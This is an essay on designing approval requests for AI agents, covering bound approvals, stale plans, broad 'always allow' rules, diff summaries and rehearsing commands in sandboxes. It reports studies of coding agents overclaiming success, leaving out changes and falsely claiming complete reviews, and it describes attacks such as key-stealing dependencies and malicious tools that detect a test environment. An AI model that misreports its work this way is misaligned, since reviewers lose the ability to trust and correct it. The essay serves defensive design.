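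Castillo and colleagues list several ways to abuse that trust. The creator of a worthless token can give it the name of a valuable one. A token name that contains the words "to vitalik.eth" can make a sentence seem to name the wrong recipient. Agent approvals have the same problem when they insert outside text into a sentence. For example, "Send budget to Ana to Bob" might mean that Bob is about to receive a file called "budget to Ana". Showing the file and the recipient on separate lines prevents this confusion. ERC-7730 also requires a clear warning, such as "Unknown token", when the wallet can't verify something.

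### Refusing an approval that has gone stale

An action can also become unsafe if the situation changes after the reviewer approves it. Terraform, HashiCorp's tool for setting up servers and other computing infrastructure, deals with this by tying a plan to the situation in which it was made.

Terraform can save a list of proposed changes to a file so that someone can review them before Terraform carries them out. HashiCorp's *Create a Terraform plan* says that applying the file makes only the changes in it, even on a different machine at a later time. Users can't add planning options when they apply it. According to HashiCorp's *terraform apply command*, Terraform treats passing the file as approval of the changes, including deletions, so it doesn't ask for confirmation. It has no way to check whether anyone has read the plan.

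Terraform also keeps a record, called the state, of the infrastructure, and gives each new version of this record a higher number. A saved plan contains the number of the version it was based on. According to a reply in *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*, Terraform rejects the plan as stale unless this number equals the latest one when someone applies the plan.

The check can reject plans that are still fine. The user who asked the question ran two workflows that shared part of their setup, and found that a plan could be rejected as stale even though the state's contents had not changed. The check can also pass an outdated plan, because the version number stays the same when someone alters a server by hand, outside Terraform. For an agent, it would be better to compare what the action depends on, such as the contents of a file it will overwrite or the members of a mailing list.

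When Terraform rejects a stale plan, it doesn't show the user what changed. A user whose plan was a couple of days old asked about this in *Showing what has changed on stale plan* and learned that Terraform can't directly compare two plans. The suggested workaround was to print both as text and compare the text. A host program that asks for approval again should do this comparison itself, so that the reviewer doesn't have to reread the whole request to find one changed line.

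### What "always allow" allows

"Allow once" can be bound to a single record, but "Always allow" usually approves any action that fits a pattern, and later actions that fit it run without a request. The reviewer therefore permits many commands after seeing only one.

Approval can also take very little effort to grant. When OpenClaw sends a request through the chat service Matrix, the reviewer can answer with a tick emoji to allow the command once, a cross to refuse it, or an infinity sign to allow it always.

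In an example from OpenClaw's documentation, someone permanently allows `rg -n TODO`, which searches files for the word "TODO". The saved permission includes that command for reference, but its rule contains only the location of the `rg` program, so it allows `rg` with any arguments. One of the program's options runs another program on every file it searches, so the saved permission can also allow other software to run.

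OpenClaw can also restrict a command's arguments, and some permissions saved from an approval card match only the exact arguments. For example, a rule can allow `python3 safe.py` and no other Python script. But such rules are easy to get wrong. If the pattern doesn't mark where the arguments begin, a rule for `safe.py` can also match `unsafe.py`. And if an older rule already allows `python3` with any arguments, adding a narrower rule changes nothing because the old rule still applies, but the user may think they have tightened the agent's permissions.

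The approval request should therefore show the pattern and give examples of what else it allows. Suppose an agent wants to upload a draft to a team's shared project with Git:

```
Run this command?       Folder: /home/ana/report

  git push origin draft

[Allow once]   [Refuse]

[Always allow commands starting "git push origin"]

  This would also allow:
    git push origin main --force
        can overwrite the team's main version
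    git push origin --delete draft
        deletes the team's copy of the draft

  For: this agent, in this folder, until 31 December
  To withdraw: Settings > Permissions
```

Without the examples, the pattern looks like permission to upload drafts. The host program can find these examples by testing its actual rule against a list of risky commands. This is more reliable than a general description, which can be wrong, like the warning in Claude Cowork that misstated how long a permission would last. The list can't include every risky command, so a pattern with no examples may still be unsafe. A button that always allows only this exact command would be useful for people who don't need the wider permission.

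Even an exact command can do different things at different times. `git push origin draft` uploads whatever the `draft` branch contains when it runs, and, as with `make clean`, other files can make it do more than its text shows. *Approval Laundering* (Wang, 2026) makes the general point that checking a command's recorded details can't reveal effects that arise only when it runs.

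## Summaries of changes written by a model

Binding makes sure that the approved change is the one that runs, but this does little good if nobody has read the change. An agent that tidies up a program can edit dozens of files and produce a diff thousands of lines long. Most people won't read all of that before they click Approve, so they rely on a summary.

The model that made the change usually writes the summary too. This is convenient because the model already has the task and its own edits available, but it also means that the summary repeats the model's mistakes. If the model wrongly concludes that it has fixed a bug, the summary will describe the bug as fixed.

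Most of the evidence on model-written summaries comes from pull requests. These resemble approval requests for large edits, because a person reads a title, a description and a diff and decides whether to accept the change. According to *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026), reviewers depend on the title and description to understand the reason for a change and its scope. The paper proposes that a model draft the description and the author of the change correct it. That works when a person wrote the code, but when an agent wrote it, there may be nobody who knows the change well enough to correct the description.

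The description may also be all that anyone reads. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that agents had opened in popular projects. Of these, 61.38% had no recorded review, and 84.0% had no review or only reviews by other agents. People can read a change without leaving a comment, so the share that nobody read is lower than these figures.

### Ways a summary can mislead

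A summary can leave out a change. In 2018, an attacker added a dependency (an outside package that a program relies on) to event-stream, a widely used JavaScript library. The dependency contained a back door for stealing Bitcoin keys. The note saved with the change described a routine update, and the back door went unnoticed for months, as Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) recount in *CodeFuse-CommitEval*. The attacker left this out of the note deliberately, but an agent that omits a dependency by mistake misleads a reviewer in the same way.

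A summary can also list a change the agent never made, such as new tests when no test file has changed. This error is easier to catch than an omission because the reviewer knows what to look for.

A summary can mislead through emphasis even when every statement in it is true. For example, "Refactors the login code and updates configuration" may be accurate for a diff that renames some functions and also opens a private page to the public. The summary gives most of its words to the refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does) and describes the change in access only as "updates configuration". Researchers will struggle to count this kind of error because no single claim is false.

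Finally, a summary can say what a change is meant to do when the reviewer needs to know what it actually does. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He et al., 2026) describes an agent that had to repair a program whose database tables were missing. The agent added code and reported that this "ensures tables exist". The user restarted the server and got the same errors, because the new code discarded every database instruction that began with a comment, and every instruction began with one. The agent had made the edit it reported, so comparing the summary with the list of edited files would not have exposed the problem.

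### How often descriptions and changes disagree

Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, studied 23,247 closed pull requests by five coding agents. A program scored each description between 0 and 1, based on whether its length suited the size of the change, whether the kinds of file it mentioned had changed, and whether its wording fitted the type of task. The researchers counted any score below 0.61 as a clear mismatch and found 406 (1.7%).

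The true rate is probably higher. Two of the researchers labelled 600 pull requests by hand and found that the score had caught only 54.8% of the mismatches, and that 74.2% of the descriptions it flagged were real mismatches. Applying those rates to the whole collection gives about 2.4%, though this is rough because the 600 were not a simple random sample. The score also does not detect small omissions. A careful description of a large login refactor would score well on length, file types and wording even if it left out one changed security setting.

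Gong and colleagues classified 432 descriptions that were partly or wholly inaccurate. In 45.4% of them the agent claimed changes it had not made, in 22.0% it left out significant changes, and in 18.8% it wrote only generic or placeholder text. For refactoring, omissions were the most common error, at 40.5%. Reviewers may miss these omissions, because a refactor should not change a program's behaviour and so gives them little reason to look closely.

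Reviewers accepted 28.3% of the pull requests with a clear mismatch and 80.0% of the others. The lower rate is largely due to GitHub Copilot, which produced 234 of the 406 mismatches. Reviewers accepted only 3.4% of those. Many may have been unfinished jobs, since Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to look for empty diffs and for labels that mark work in progress. Reviewers accepted 107 of the remaining 172, or 62%, so a mismatched description did not stop most of them, though some of that code may have been good.

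Yang and colleagues used a stricter test and found a far higher rate. They sampled reports from real conversations between developers and coding agents, and checked each claim against the record of what the agent had done. Of 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one claim that the record contradicted or did not support.

The two rates measure different things, because one wrong sentence was enough to fail a report in the later study but not necessarily a pull request in Gong and colleagues' test. Work reports also cover more than the diff, including whether the tests passed and whether the program now works. Most of the errors in a separate collection of 339 false or unsupported claims were about such results, with 69.3% overstating success. Yang and colleagues built that collection from cases in which a user challenged the agent and the agent conceded, so it leaves out errors that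 nobody noticed.

Models sometimes falsely claim success because they tested a different version from the one they submitted. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required reports in both trial cases, but the final file differed from every version the model had run. A host program can catch this by fingerprinting the files when the tests run. If the files in the approval request differ, it can show "Tests last passed on an earlier version".

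The length of a description reflects the agent's template, so a reviewer should not take a long, neatly formatted description as a sign of care. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined agents' fixes for slow code and found that the median description was 39 words for Codex and 393 for Copilot. For each agent, accepted and rejected fixes had descriptions of similar length.

### When an explanation helps people check

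A summary can persuade the reviewer as well as inform them. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested how explanations affect people's decisions when an AI advises them. The 1,626 participants judged whether beer and book reviews were positive or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. The researchers chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people working alone. Some participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation.

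People working with the AI did better than people or the AI alone, but the explanations added no significant benefit. On the beer reviews, participants were right 89% of the time without an explanation and 88% with one. This average combines two opposite effects. Explanations of the AI's chosen answer tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right, but on the beer reviews and logic questions they made people less accurate when it was wrong.

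The explanations for the logic questions are the closest to a model-written summary, because they were one or two sentences of prose. One of the researchers wrote a supporting argument for every wrong answer that needed one, in the same style as the explanations of the right answers. An agent can likewise make a sensible case in its summary for a change that the reviewer should refuse.

The book reviews were an exception, because explaining the AI's wrong answers there improved accuracy by 5% over showing its confidence alone. Most people could spot the AI's mistakes on those reviews without help, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that this taught them to rely on it less.

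In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) found a case where explanations do help. They ran five studies in which 731 people had to find the right exit from a maze. A simulated AI suggested one of four exits and was usually wrong on one maze in five. Some participants saw its route highlighted on the maze. Others got the same route as a list of directions, such as "left, up, right". When the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall.

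In the largest mazes, people who saw the highlighted route accepted fewer of the AI's wrong exits than people who saw no explanation. Written directions made no difference. Both contained the same information, but people with written directions had to trace every step on the maze to find the mistake, and trusting the AI was easier. Highlighting didn't help in small mazes, which people could easily solve themselves.

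Another version turned the route blue from the point where it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong exit, but that is a very small group, and the software needed the location of the mistake before it could mark it.

A model's summary of a diff is easier to check when each claim links to the relevant lines, because otherwise the reader has to search the code for each thing it mentions. Hossain and colleagues' comparison of short descriptions with exact arguments suggests the same.

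The comparison with mazes has limits. Anyone can see that a route crosses a wall, but the line `member_list: public` only helps a reviewer who knows what the setting does. A summary can also leave out the mistake, which a route can't do because it has to reach an exit. The participants met wrong suggestions regularly, while someone who approves fifty sound requests in a row has less and less reason to check the next one. Neither experiment involved approving an agent's actions, so they support making claims easy to check but don't show how many bad approvals this would prevent. Results from code review may not carry over fully either, since people who read code changes carefully can still approve other actions carelessly.

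### One diff under four designs

Suppose a choir has a website with a private list of its members' addresses. Its secretary asks an agent to tidy up the login code. The agent edits 14 files, adding 412 lines and removing 388. Thirteen of the files contain the refactor. In the other, the agent changes one access setting, which opens the member list to anyone on the internet. The request shows the agent's own summary:

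```
Approve these changes?

  Login refactor. Moves the login code into one
  module, renames functions and updates the tests.

[Approve]   [Refuse]   [Show diff]
```

Every statement is true, but the summary leaves out the only change that visitors would notice.

**Facts counted by the host program.** The host program can compute some facts directly from the diff:

```
14 files changed      412 lines added, 388 removed
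Files deleted         0
New dependencies      0
File permissions      unchanged
Settings files        1 changed: config/access.yml
```

A model doesn't write these lines, so it can't leave one out or get it wrong. A count of new dependencies would have shown the addition to event-stream, whatever the contributor wrote in the accompanying note. But counts don't show what a change does. The secretary can see that a settings file changed but has to open it to find out how.

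The labels can also mislead. "File permissions unchanged" refers to who may open or run the files on the computer, but a hurried reader could easily think it means that access to the website is unchanged. The last line appears only if a developer has told the host program which files contain settings. If the agent had made the same change in an ordinary code file, the card would have shown 14 edited files and nothing unusual.

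**A summary by a second model.** Another model can read the diff and describe it afresh. It should not see the first model's summary, which it might simply rephrase. At its best, the result is the most useful of the four designs, because it states the effect in plain language:

```
Moves the login code into one module.
Lets people who are not logged in see the
member list.
```

However, the second model may not read the whole diff. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models five review tasks, such as checking a billing service's code for security faults. The files in each task were short enough for the model to take in all at once. Yet the agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of runs, even though reading a single line counted as opening a file. In 80.4% of those runs, the final report either falsely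 claimed a complete review or did not disclose that files were left unopened. Agents that made the false claim missed planted faults at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened every file.

For the choir's website, a second model could read only 11 of the 14 files and still write a confident summary of them all. The host program can prevent this by putting the entire diff into the model's input. If the diff is too long, the host program can track which parts the model opened and list the rest on the card as unread.

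The model can also misread what it has opened. *Hallucinations in Code Change to Natural Language Generation* (Liu, Lin and Thongtanunam, 2025) checked three models' short descriptions of code changes and found errors, such as invented or contradictory details, in 14–22% of them. In one case, a model described a fix for version 3 of a protocol when the code dealt with versions below 3. The models were small and large current ones should do much better, so the rates are out of date, but a reviewer would still find this kind of error hard to spot.

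A second model that reviews a change can also raise false alarms. *HalluJudge* (2026) shows a model warning that a change let attackers tamper with database queries, although the change did not touch any query. In a case from *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026), a reviewing agent claimed that a change had removed required setup steps and would break the program, but a developer replied that the steps had never existed.

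The second model can instead check the first one's summary. Zhang and colleagues tested six openly available models on 52,127 pairs of messages and code changes, in which another model had altered some of the messages to make them wrong. On average, the six models caught 63.8% of the wrong messages and wrongly flagged 14% of the accurate ones. The paper reports the reverse, that the models caught 86% of the wrong messages and passed 63.8% of the accurate ones, but its breakdown by type of error fits only the reading given here. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the breakdown implies that it caught 73.05% of the wrong messages, the same figure that the main results list for accurate messages.

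Such a checker would produce mostly false alarms if wrong summaries were rare. At Gong and colleagues' rate of 1.7%, 17 of every 1,000 summaries would be wrong. The checker would catch about 11 of them but also flag about 138 accurate summaries, so only 7% of its warnings would be correct. If 37% of summaries were wrong, as in the work reports that Yang and colleagues sampled, nearly three-quarters of the warnings would be correct.

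With a plain prompt, the six models caught an average of 47% of false purposes, compared with 66% of invented changes and 64% of omissions. One message claimed that deleting a line used for debugging would improve monitoring, when the programmer had deleted it to fix a bug. The diff showed the deletion, and the model whose answers Zhang and colleagues print accepted the message under all four prompts they tried. Reviewers often can't check a purpose against the diff, so a summary for approval should describe only the effects of a change.

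Newer models do better. Yang and colleagues built a checker on GPT-6 Astra that lists the claims in a report, compares each with the agent's records and quotes the evidence. It scored 93.06%, the average of its scores on faithful and unfaithful reports. The same model scored about 13 points lower when it was just asked to find unfaithful claims. But a checker that goes claim by claim would probably pass the summary about the choir's website, because every claim in that summary is true.

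**Claims linked to lines.** Here the model has to name the lines that support each claim, and the reviewer can open them with one click:

```
Moves the login code into one module
    11 files  [view lines]
Renames functions
    the same 11 files  [view lines]
Updates the tests
    2 files  [view lines]
```

An invented change stands out because the model has no lines to link to. The host program should check that the linked lines exist and copy them directly from the diff, so that the model can't alter them. The host program can't confirm that the lines support the claim, though, and a link to irrelevant code may reassure people who never open it. Some claims, such as "Behaviour is unchanged", can't be linked to particular lines. Checking that claim would require reading the whole diff and probably running the changed code. The card should mark such claims as unsupported.

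Links make the choir's summary easier to check, but they don't show what it leaves out. The secretary could open every link, find every claim correct, and still not see `config/access.yml`.

**A list of what the summary leaves out.** Once the claims have links, the host program can subtract the linked lines from the diff and show what remains:

```
Not covered by the summary: 1 of 14 files

  config/access.yml, line 12
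    -  member_list: members
    +  member_list: public
```

This exposes the omission without relying on a model to detect it. It is the only one of the four designs aimed directly at changes that a summary leaves out. It doesn't address false claims and, like the counts, it doesn't explain what the setting does.

The list of changes that no claim in the summary covers should go line by line, because a summary can mention a file and still leave out the important change in it. Vague claims are a bigger weakness, because the list will be empty if the model links "General clean-up" to all 14 files. To guard against this, the host program can always show changes to settings, dependencies and permissions in full, even when a claim covers them. These changes should come first, since the list may run to hundreds of lines on an untidy diff.

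The designs cover each other's gaps well enough to share a card:

```
Approve these changes?     14 files, +412 −388 lines

An approval request can show changes that the agent's summary leaves out. For example, it can show that the agent would change `member_list` from `members` to `public` on line 12 of `config/access.yml`, with a note written by a second model that this would likely let anyone see the member list.

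  THE AGENT'S SUMMARY
  Moves the login code into one module   [11 files]
  Renames functions                      [11 files]
  Updates the tests                      [2 files]

  0 files deleted, 0 new dependencies

[Approve all]  [Leave out access.yml]  [Refuse]
```

The card first shows the change that the agent's summary omitted, because the summary would otherwise set the reader's expectations. It labels the second model's sentence as written by a model and puts it directly below the two lines it describes, so the reader can check it in a few seconds. The middle button lets the secretary keep the refactor without publishing everyone's address. Choosing it changes the diff, which then needs a new fingerprint and another test run.

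Even this card describes only the current diff. If the agent had opened the member list in an earlier request, a summary of the login refactor would not mention that.

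## Showing side effects before they are final

A reviewer who distrusts the summary of a file edit can check the diff, but a shell command has no diff until it has run. In Wu and colleagues' example, `make clean && make`, the reviewer can't tell from the full command or a binding whether the Makefile will delete temporary files or the source code.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of coding agents damaging or leaking files, or of flaws that would let them do so. In 31 of the reports, part of the cause was an approval request that showed a command without its effects. One such request was for `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. Of the reports that made clear whether the user could recover, 40% described a permanent loss. People are more likely to report disasters than near misses,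 so the share of incidents that end in permanent loss is probably lower in ordinary use. In 68% of the cases that recorded the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong.

A host program can get information about side effects from the tool maker's labels, a model's prediction, the tool's dry run, or a run of the command in a copy of the project. It can also hold the agent's changes back for review, or let them take effect and offer an undo.

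### Labels, predictions and dry runs

Labels are the easiest source of information about a tool's side effects. Many tools connect to agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that lets a tool's maker label it as read-only, as destructive, or as reaching the outside world. The host program can read these labels instantly, but they describe the tool in general, not the particular call. A shell tool has the same label whether it is about to list a folder or delete it. Under the standard, host programs also should not rely on labels from sources they don't trust.

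Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, compared the labels of 481 tools with their own ratings of how hard each tool's actions are to undo, and found that the two differed for 118 tools. By the ratings, a host program that followed the labels would have run 20 tools without the approval they needed, and asked for approval for 41 that were safe enough to run without it. The ratings are not a reliable standard either, because an AI helped to draft them, and when Sufi reviewed 148 of them, also with AI help, only 75 stayed the same. Some of the disagreement came from different assumptions, such as whether an outsider might already have seen the change. Waghmare and Sufi treat any tool without a rating as irreversible by default, which is sensible.

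A language model can predict the side effects of a particular call before it runs. ToolEmu, a research system from 2024, used a language model to simulate tools so that researchers could look for risky behaviour without running the real ones. Wu and colleagues point out that such a prediction may differ from what the code does. Without the Makefile, a model will probably predict that `make clean` deletes temporary files, as it usually does, even if this Makefile makes it do something else. A host program can improve the prediction by giving the model the files that the command refers to, but this takes time and doesn't work for a compiled program whose source code is missing.

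In a dry run, a tool lists the changes it would make. `make -n clean` prints the commands in the Makefile without running most of them, which would show the command that deletes the source code in Wu and colleagues' example. But if the Makefile calls a script, the dry run prints the script's name but not its contents. Makefiles can also mark lines to run even during a dry run, so a dry run is not a safe way to inspect a stranger's project.

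*GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) suggests that online services should offer dry runs as previews for users to approve. It mentions that Amazon's cloud service AWS and the server management system Kubernetes already have dry runs, but describes them as a way to test whether a call would succeed. A reviewer learns little from "This deletion would succeed". A useful preview has to list the changes, as Terraform's saved plan does, and the tool's maker has to keep the preview consistent with what the tool does.

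### Running the command in a copy

Wu and colleagues built a system called Caper that runs the command before anyone approves it. The agent works inside a container, an isolated environment with its own files and, in this case, no network access. For each command, Caper goes through five steps:

1. It saves a snapshot of the container.
2. It runs the command once, with a time limit, and records what the command asks the operating system to do, such as opening a file or contacting a server. It holds back the command's output from the agent.
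3. It compares the files before and after, and condenses everything into a short effects report.
4. A language model reads the report together with the command, the user's request and the earlier conversation, and decides whether to allow the command.
5. If the model allows it, Caper keeps the changed files and passes the output to the agent. If the model blocks it, Caper restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason.

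The command has already run by the time the person approves it, so it does not have to run again. Any effects that stay inside the container are therefore the same ones the person approved.

The effects report has four main kinds of entry:

- **Files** that the command created, changed or deleted, with a diff if they are small text files.
- **Connections** that it tried to make, where to, and whether each one worked, failed or reached a simulated service.
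- **Output** that the command displayed.
- **Protected files** that it read, such as those containing passwords or keys, even if nothing else followed.

For output and connections, the report also lists files that the same process had already read, since the data may have come from them. An earlier read suggests a link but doesn't prove it, so each entry includes the basis for it. If the output seems to contain a password, the report gives the type of secret but never the secret itself.

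The median raw record for a command is 62.5 KB, but Caper aims to keep the report below 4 KiB, roughly 4,000 characters, and never lets it exceed 8 KiB. When a report is too long, Caper first groups the source files by folder, then replaces them with counts, and finally summarises the file changes. The report always includes whether the command finished, how many events of each type Caper observed, how many it left out, and what remains uncertain. Without these counts, a reader could not tell whether a report was short because the command did very little or because Caper ran out of space.

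One command in the tests was `python3 scripts/check-deps.py`, apparently a check of the other software that a project needs. In plainer words than Caper's, its report was:

```
Finished         With a partial failure
Protected file   Read .env
Output           165 bytes, after reading .env
Connections      3 destinations, 16 attempts each
                 All failed: no network
Files changed    None
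Observed         353 file records, 3 processes
```

Projects often keep passwords in a file called `.env`, and a dependency check doesn't need to read that file and then contact outside servers. The model blocked the command, which it would have had no reason to do from the command's text alone.

### What the effects reports changed

Wu and colleagues tested Caper on two sets of tasks. The first came from *SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), which has 716 small software projects where an agent could do real damage inside a container. Some projects include a file with malicious instructions. Others let the agent choose a needlessly dangerous method, or include a note warning that the requested step would be unsafe there. Wu and colleagues used the 682 tasks that need only a shell.

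They built the second set, YoloFS-Ext, by extending the tests of Zhong and colleagues. In each of its 102 dangerous tasks, the user asks the agent to run a tool that does its job but also deletes or overwrites a file it should leave alone. Each task also has a harmless version that differs only in the tool's code, so a reviewer who sees only the request and the command cannot tell the two apart.

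On SABER, 6.7% of tasks ended in harm with Caper, compared with 14.8–21.2% with six existing systems. On YoloFS-Ext, 7.8% ended in harm with Caper, compared with 35.3–94.1% with the existing systems. Caper blocked the command in one of the 102 harmless twins (1.0%).

Wu and colleagues corrected SABER's scoring after they found that it marked harmless commands as harmful, but Caper also had the lowest harm rate under the original scoring, at 9.0%. Each system attempted each task only once. The comparison between systems is more informative than any single rate, because the rates depend heavily on the agent. Hu and colleagues found that even the best of 13 models caused harm in more than 54% of SABER tasks, while the newer model that Wu and colleagues used did so in 19.7% without any approval step.

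Caper made the agent safer on SABER, but the agent got less useful work done, safely completing 48.6% of tasks, down from 57.4% without approval. On the dangerous YoloFS-Ext tasks, safe completions rose from 17.6% to 60.8%, because the agent could use the reason for a refusal to find another way to do the task. In one task, a tool for publishing a website also overwrote a source file. After Caper restored the file and explained the problem, the agent copied the website's files itself.

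The most useful test for the design of approval requests compared predicted effects with observed ones. The same model made the decisions each time, with different information about the YoloFS-Ext tasks:

| Information given to the deciding model | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Command and conversation | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
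| The same, plus observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| Observed effects, without diffs | 13.7% | 2.9% |

The model making the predictions could read up to 16 files, following references between them up to three levels deep. Predictions prevented at least as much harm as observations did. The difference between 3.9% and 7.8% is only four tasks, so it may be chance. But the predictions left the deciding model uncertain, and it still blocked most of the harmless twins, including every one with a compiled tool. People warned about three in five harmless commands would soon stop taking the warnings seriously.

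The diffs mattered because "Changed app.js" doesn't show what changed in the file, whereas "Deleted README.md" is clear enough on its own. When Wu and colleagues removed the diffs, harmful overwrites rose from three to ten, while harmful deletions fell from five to four.

A language model made all of these decisions, so the tests don't show how well people would use an effects report. When a weaker model made the decisions, showing it observed effects cut its blocking of harmless twins from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harm did not fall and may have risen, from 25.5% to 33.3%. The reports made that model more willing to approve without making it better at noticing danger. A hurried person could similarly take a neat list of effects as reassurance.

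The median report was 0.9 KB, or about a paragraph of text, which is short enough for a person to read. But some entries need interpretation. In one task, a database update also deleted three tables, and the report showed only that the database file had shrunk from 32 KB to 20 KB. The model inferred that data had been lost. A card for people should name the missing tables, which would require software that can read the database.

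Caper adds about half a second to each allowed command and 1.5 seconds to each blocked one, on top of the roughly three seconds the model takes to decide. The whole process costs about two cents per task, three times as much as running the agent without approval. The model made about ten decisions per SABER task, far more than most people would want to make themselves.

The method's main weakness is that it observes a single run. A malicious tool can detect that it is in a test environment and run harmlessly, or set up something harmful to happen later. Wu and colleagues did not test against attackers who adapt in this way. Caper also covers only shell commands and leaves file edits and other tools to the host program.

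### Holding changes back for review

Caper decides about each command separately. YoloFS, built by Zhong and colleagues, lets the agent run many commands and asks the user to review all the file changes at the end. The agent sees its changes as if they were real, but YoloFS stores them separately and leaves the original files untouched. The user can keep or discard the changes, but the agent can't make them permanent itself.

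YoloFS also takes a snapshot after each command and shows the agent which files changed, so the agent can notice a mistake and undo it. Zhong and colleagues tested this on 11 small projects in which an ordinary command, such as one that checks or tidies code, secretly damaged files. The agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight projects. In the other three, it accepted the damage as part of the job. For example, it saw that a publishing script had deleted the source folder and treated this as normal.

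The changes in those three cases were still waiting for review, so a user could have rejected them. No users took part, so it is unknown whether a user would have done so. The deleted folder would have been one entry in a list, next to changes the user had asked for.

Wu and colleagues' tests of YoloFS gave a less favourable result. Of their 102 dangerous tasks, 36 (35.3%) ended in harm, including three of the 66 in which the agent reversed at least one change and 33 of the 36 in which it reversed nothing. But Wu and colleagues judged the files as they would have reached the user, before any review. The 35.3% therefore measures how often a user would have had harm to catch, and is not directly comparable with rates of damage to the real files.

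Reviewing changes in a batch reduces interruptions. On 112 simple file tasks, a user of Claude Code would have answered an average of 0.4 requests per task with YoloFS and 0.9 without it, and the agent succeeded about equally often. Codex also averaged 0.4 without YoloFS. These counts exclude the review at the end, which could take longer than answering all the requests it replaces. After a long session, the user may face hundreds of changes and have to rely on a summary again, with all its problems. If they find a bad change, later work may already depend on it.

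Staging can't help with a secret that the agent has already read, since discarding files does not make a model or a server forget a password. YoloFS therefore asks before it lets a program read certain files. Suppose the agent runs `cargo build`, which assembles a program written in the language Rust, and an outside package in the project contains a script that tries to steal the user's login key. YoloFS pauses the script and asks:

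```
Read ~/.ssh/id_rsa?
```

This is much easier to judge than `cargo build`, because the request names the file when a program tries to open it. A user still needs to recognise `id_rsa` as a login key, so "Read your private login key?" would be better. If nobody answers in time, YoloFS blocks the read. The user can also make the answer permanent for that file, whichever command tries to read it. Wu and colleagues' version of YoloFS blocked nothing, so their results don't show how well this safeguard works.

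YoloFS has almost no effect on speed and took 3.5 seconds to make more than 100,000 changed files permanent. But it runs only on Linux and handles only files, so it can't hold back a payment or an email.

### Undoing an action afterwards

Patil and colleagues argue that people can often judge a result more easily than the code that produces it. Their system, GoEx, runs the agent's action first and then lets the user reverse it. They accept that judging the result doesn't suit every task. With an audit report, it may be better to check how someone produced it.

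For databases, GoEx can hold a change open until the user confirms it, which makes the undo reliable but can keep other users waiting. For online services, it needs a second action that reverses the first, such as deleting a message the agent posted. A developer can supply this action in advance, or a language model can write it, though Patil and colleagues admit that a model's version comes with no guarantee. GoEx records whether each reversing action worked, so that it should fail "at most once". This helps later users, but the first person affected by a failure can still lose data.

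Even a correct undo can cause damage if other people have kept working. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent change a text file, then added someone else's edit to a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy removed the agent's change but also erased the other person's edit in all four versions of the test. A method that merged both sets of changes kept the later edit. When both edits touched the same line, the merging method left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

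They found the same problem in Git and in a database. In a shared Git project, the command to undo the last saved change removed a colleague's newer change and left the agent's in place. In a database, deleting the table the agent had created also deleted a row someone had since added to it. An undo button should therefore check for later changes first, and the approval request should not overstate what the undo can reverse.

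A tool's name is not enough to support such a promise. Closing a tab, for example, can be harmless or destructive depending on the browser and the page. Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs that contained unsaved text and then reopened them. In the versions they tested, text in a plain box came back in Chromium and Firefox but was lost in Safari. Text in an editor with formatting was lost in all three.

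### Actions that reach other people

*Characterizing Unintended Consequences in Human-GUI Agent Collaboration for Web Browsing* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) draws on 221 Reddit posts and interviews with 14 users of agents that operate websites. Reported problems include agents buying the wrong item or quantity and messaging the wrong person. Users also found that too many confirmations disrupted their work, so asking about every click is not a good solution.

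Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for restoring things exactly as they were. There must be a complete record of the earlier state, the user must be able to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change. A public post can meet the first two conditions but fail the third, because people who read it before its author deleted it still know what it contained. For the same reason, Waghmare and Sufi put deliberately sending information to outsiders in their most serious category, even if the sender can delete the message.

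Payments are less clear-cut because the user may be able to get the money back. Waghmare and Sufi have a middle category for actions that someone can put right at a limited, known cost. *Revisable by Design* (2026) similarly counts an action as irreversible if nothing can compensate for it or if doing so would cost too much. A user is much more likely to recover money spent at a shop that accepts returns than the same amount transferred to a stranger.

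*POLAR* (2026) calculates a score for how reversible an action is. A host program can use such a score to determine when to stop the agent, but "Reversibility: 0.7" would not be much use to a reviewer on an approval card. The card should instead explain what undoing the action would involve, such as "The shop accepts returns for 14 days, and you pay the postage."

When an action can't be undone, Patil and colleagues recommend limiting the possible damage through permissions. An agent that only needs to read email should not be able to send it. This works without anyone reviewing the agent's actions, but it doesn't help when the task is to send email.

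Caper can't fully rehearse these actions either. When it runs a script that tries to send an email, it can record the destination and list the files the script had already read. But the email can't go out until someone approves it, so the script has to run again after approval with a working connection, which loses the advantage of approving a run that has already happened.

Blocking the network can also produce a misleading report. A script that should send 38 emails may stop after the first one fails, and the report would list only that one. Wu and colleagues suggest sending the traffic to a recording program that answers with placeholders. For email, this could be a stand-in mail server that accepts every message without delivering it. The script then keeps running, and the host program can collect everything the script tried to send.

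### What the request should state

Suppose a swimming club has cancelled a competition, and its treasurer asks an agent to refund the entry fee of 15 euros. The agent proposes a command that runs a script. The host program rehearses it with stand-ins for the mail server and the payment service, and shows this card:

```
Run this command?        Folder: /home/theo/club

  python3 refund.py gala

Rehearsed at 14:05. No money or email has gone out.

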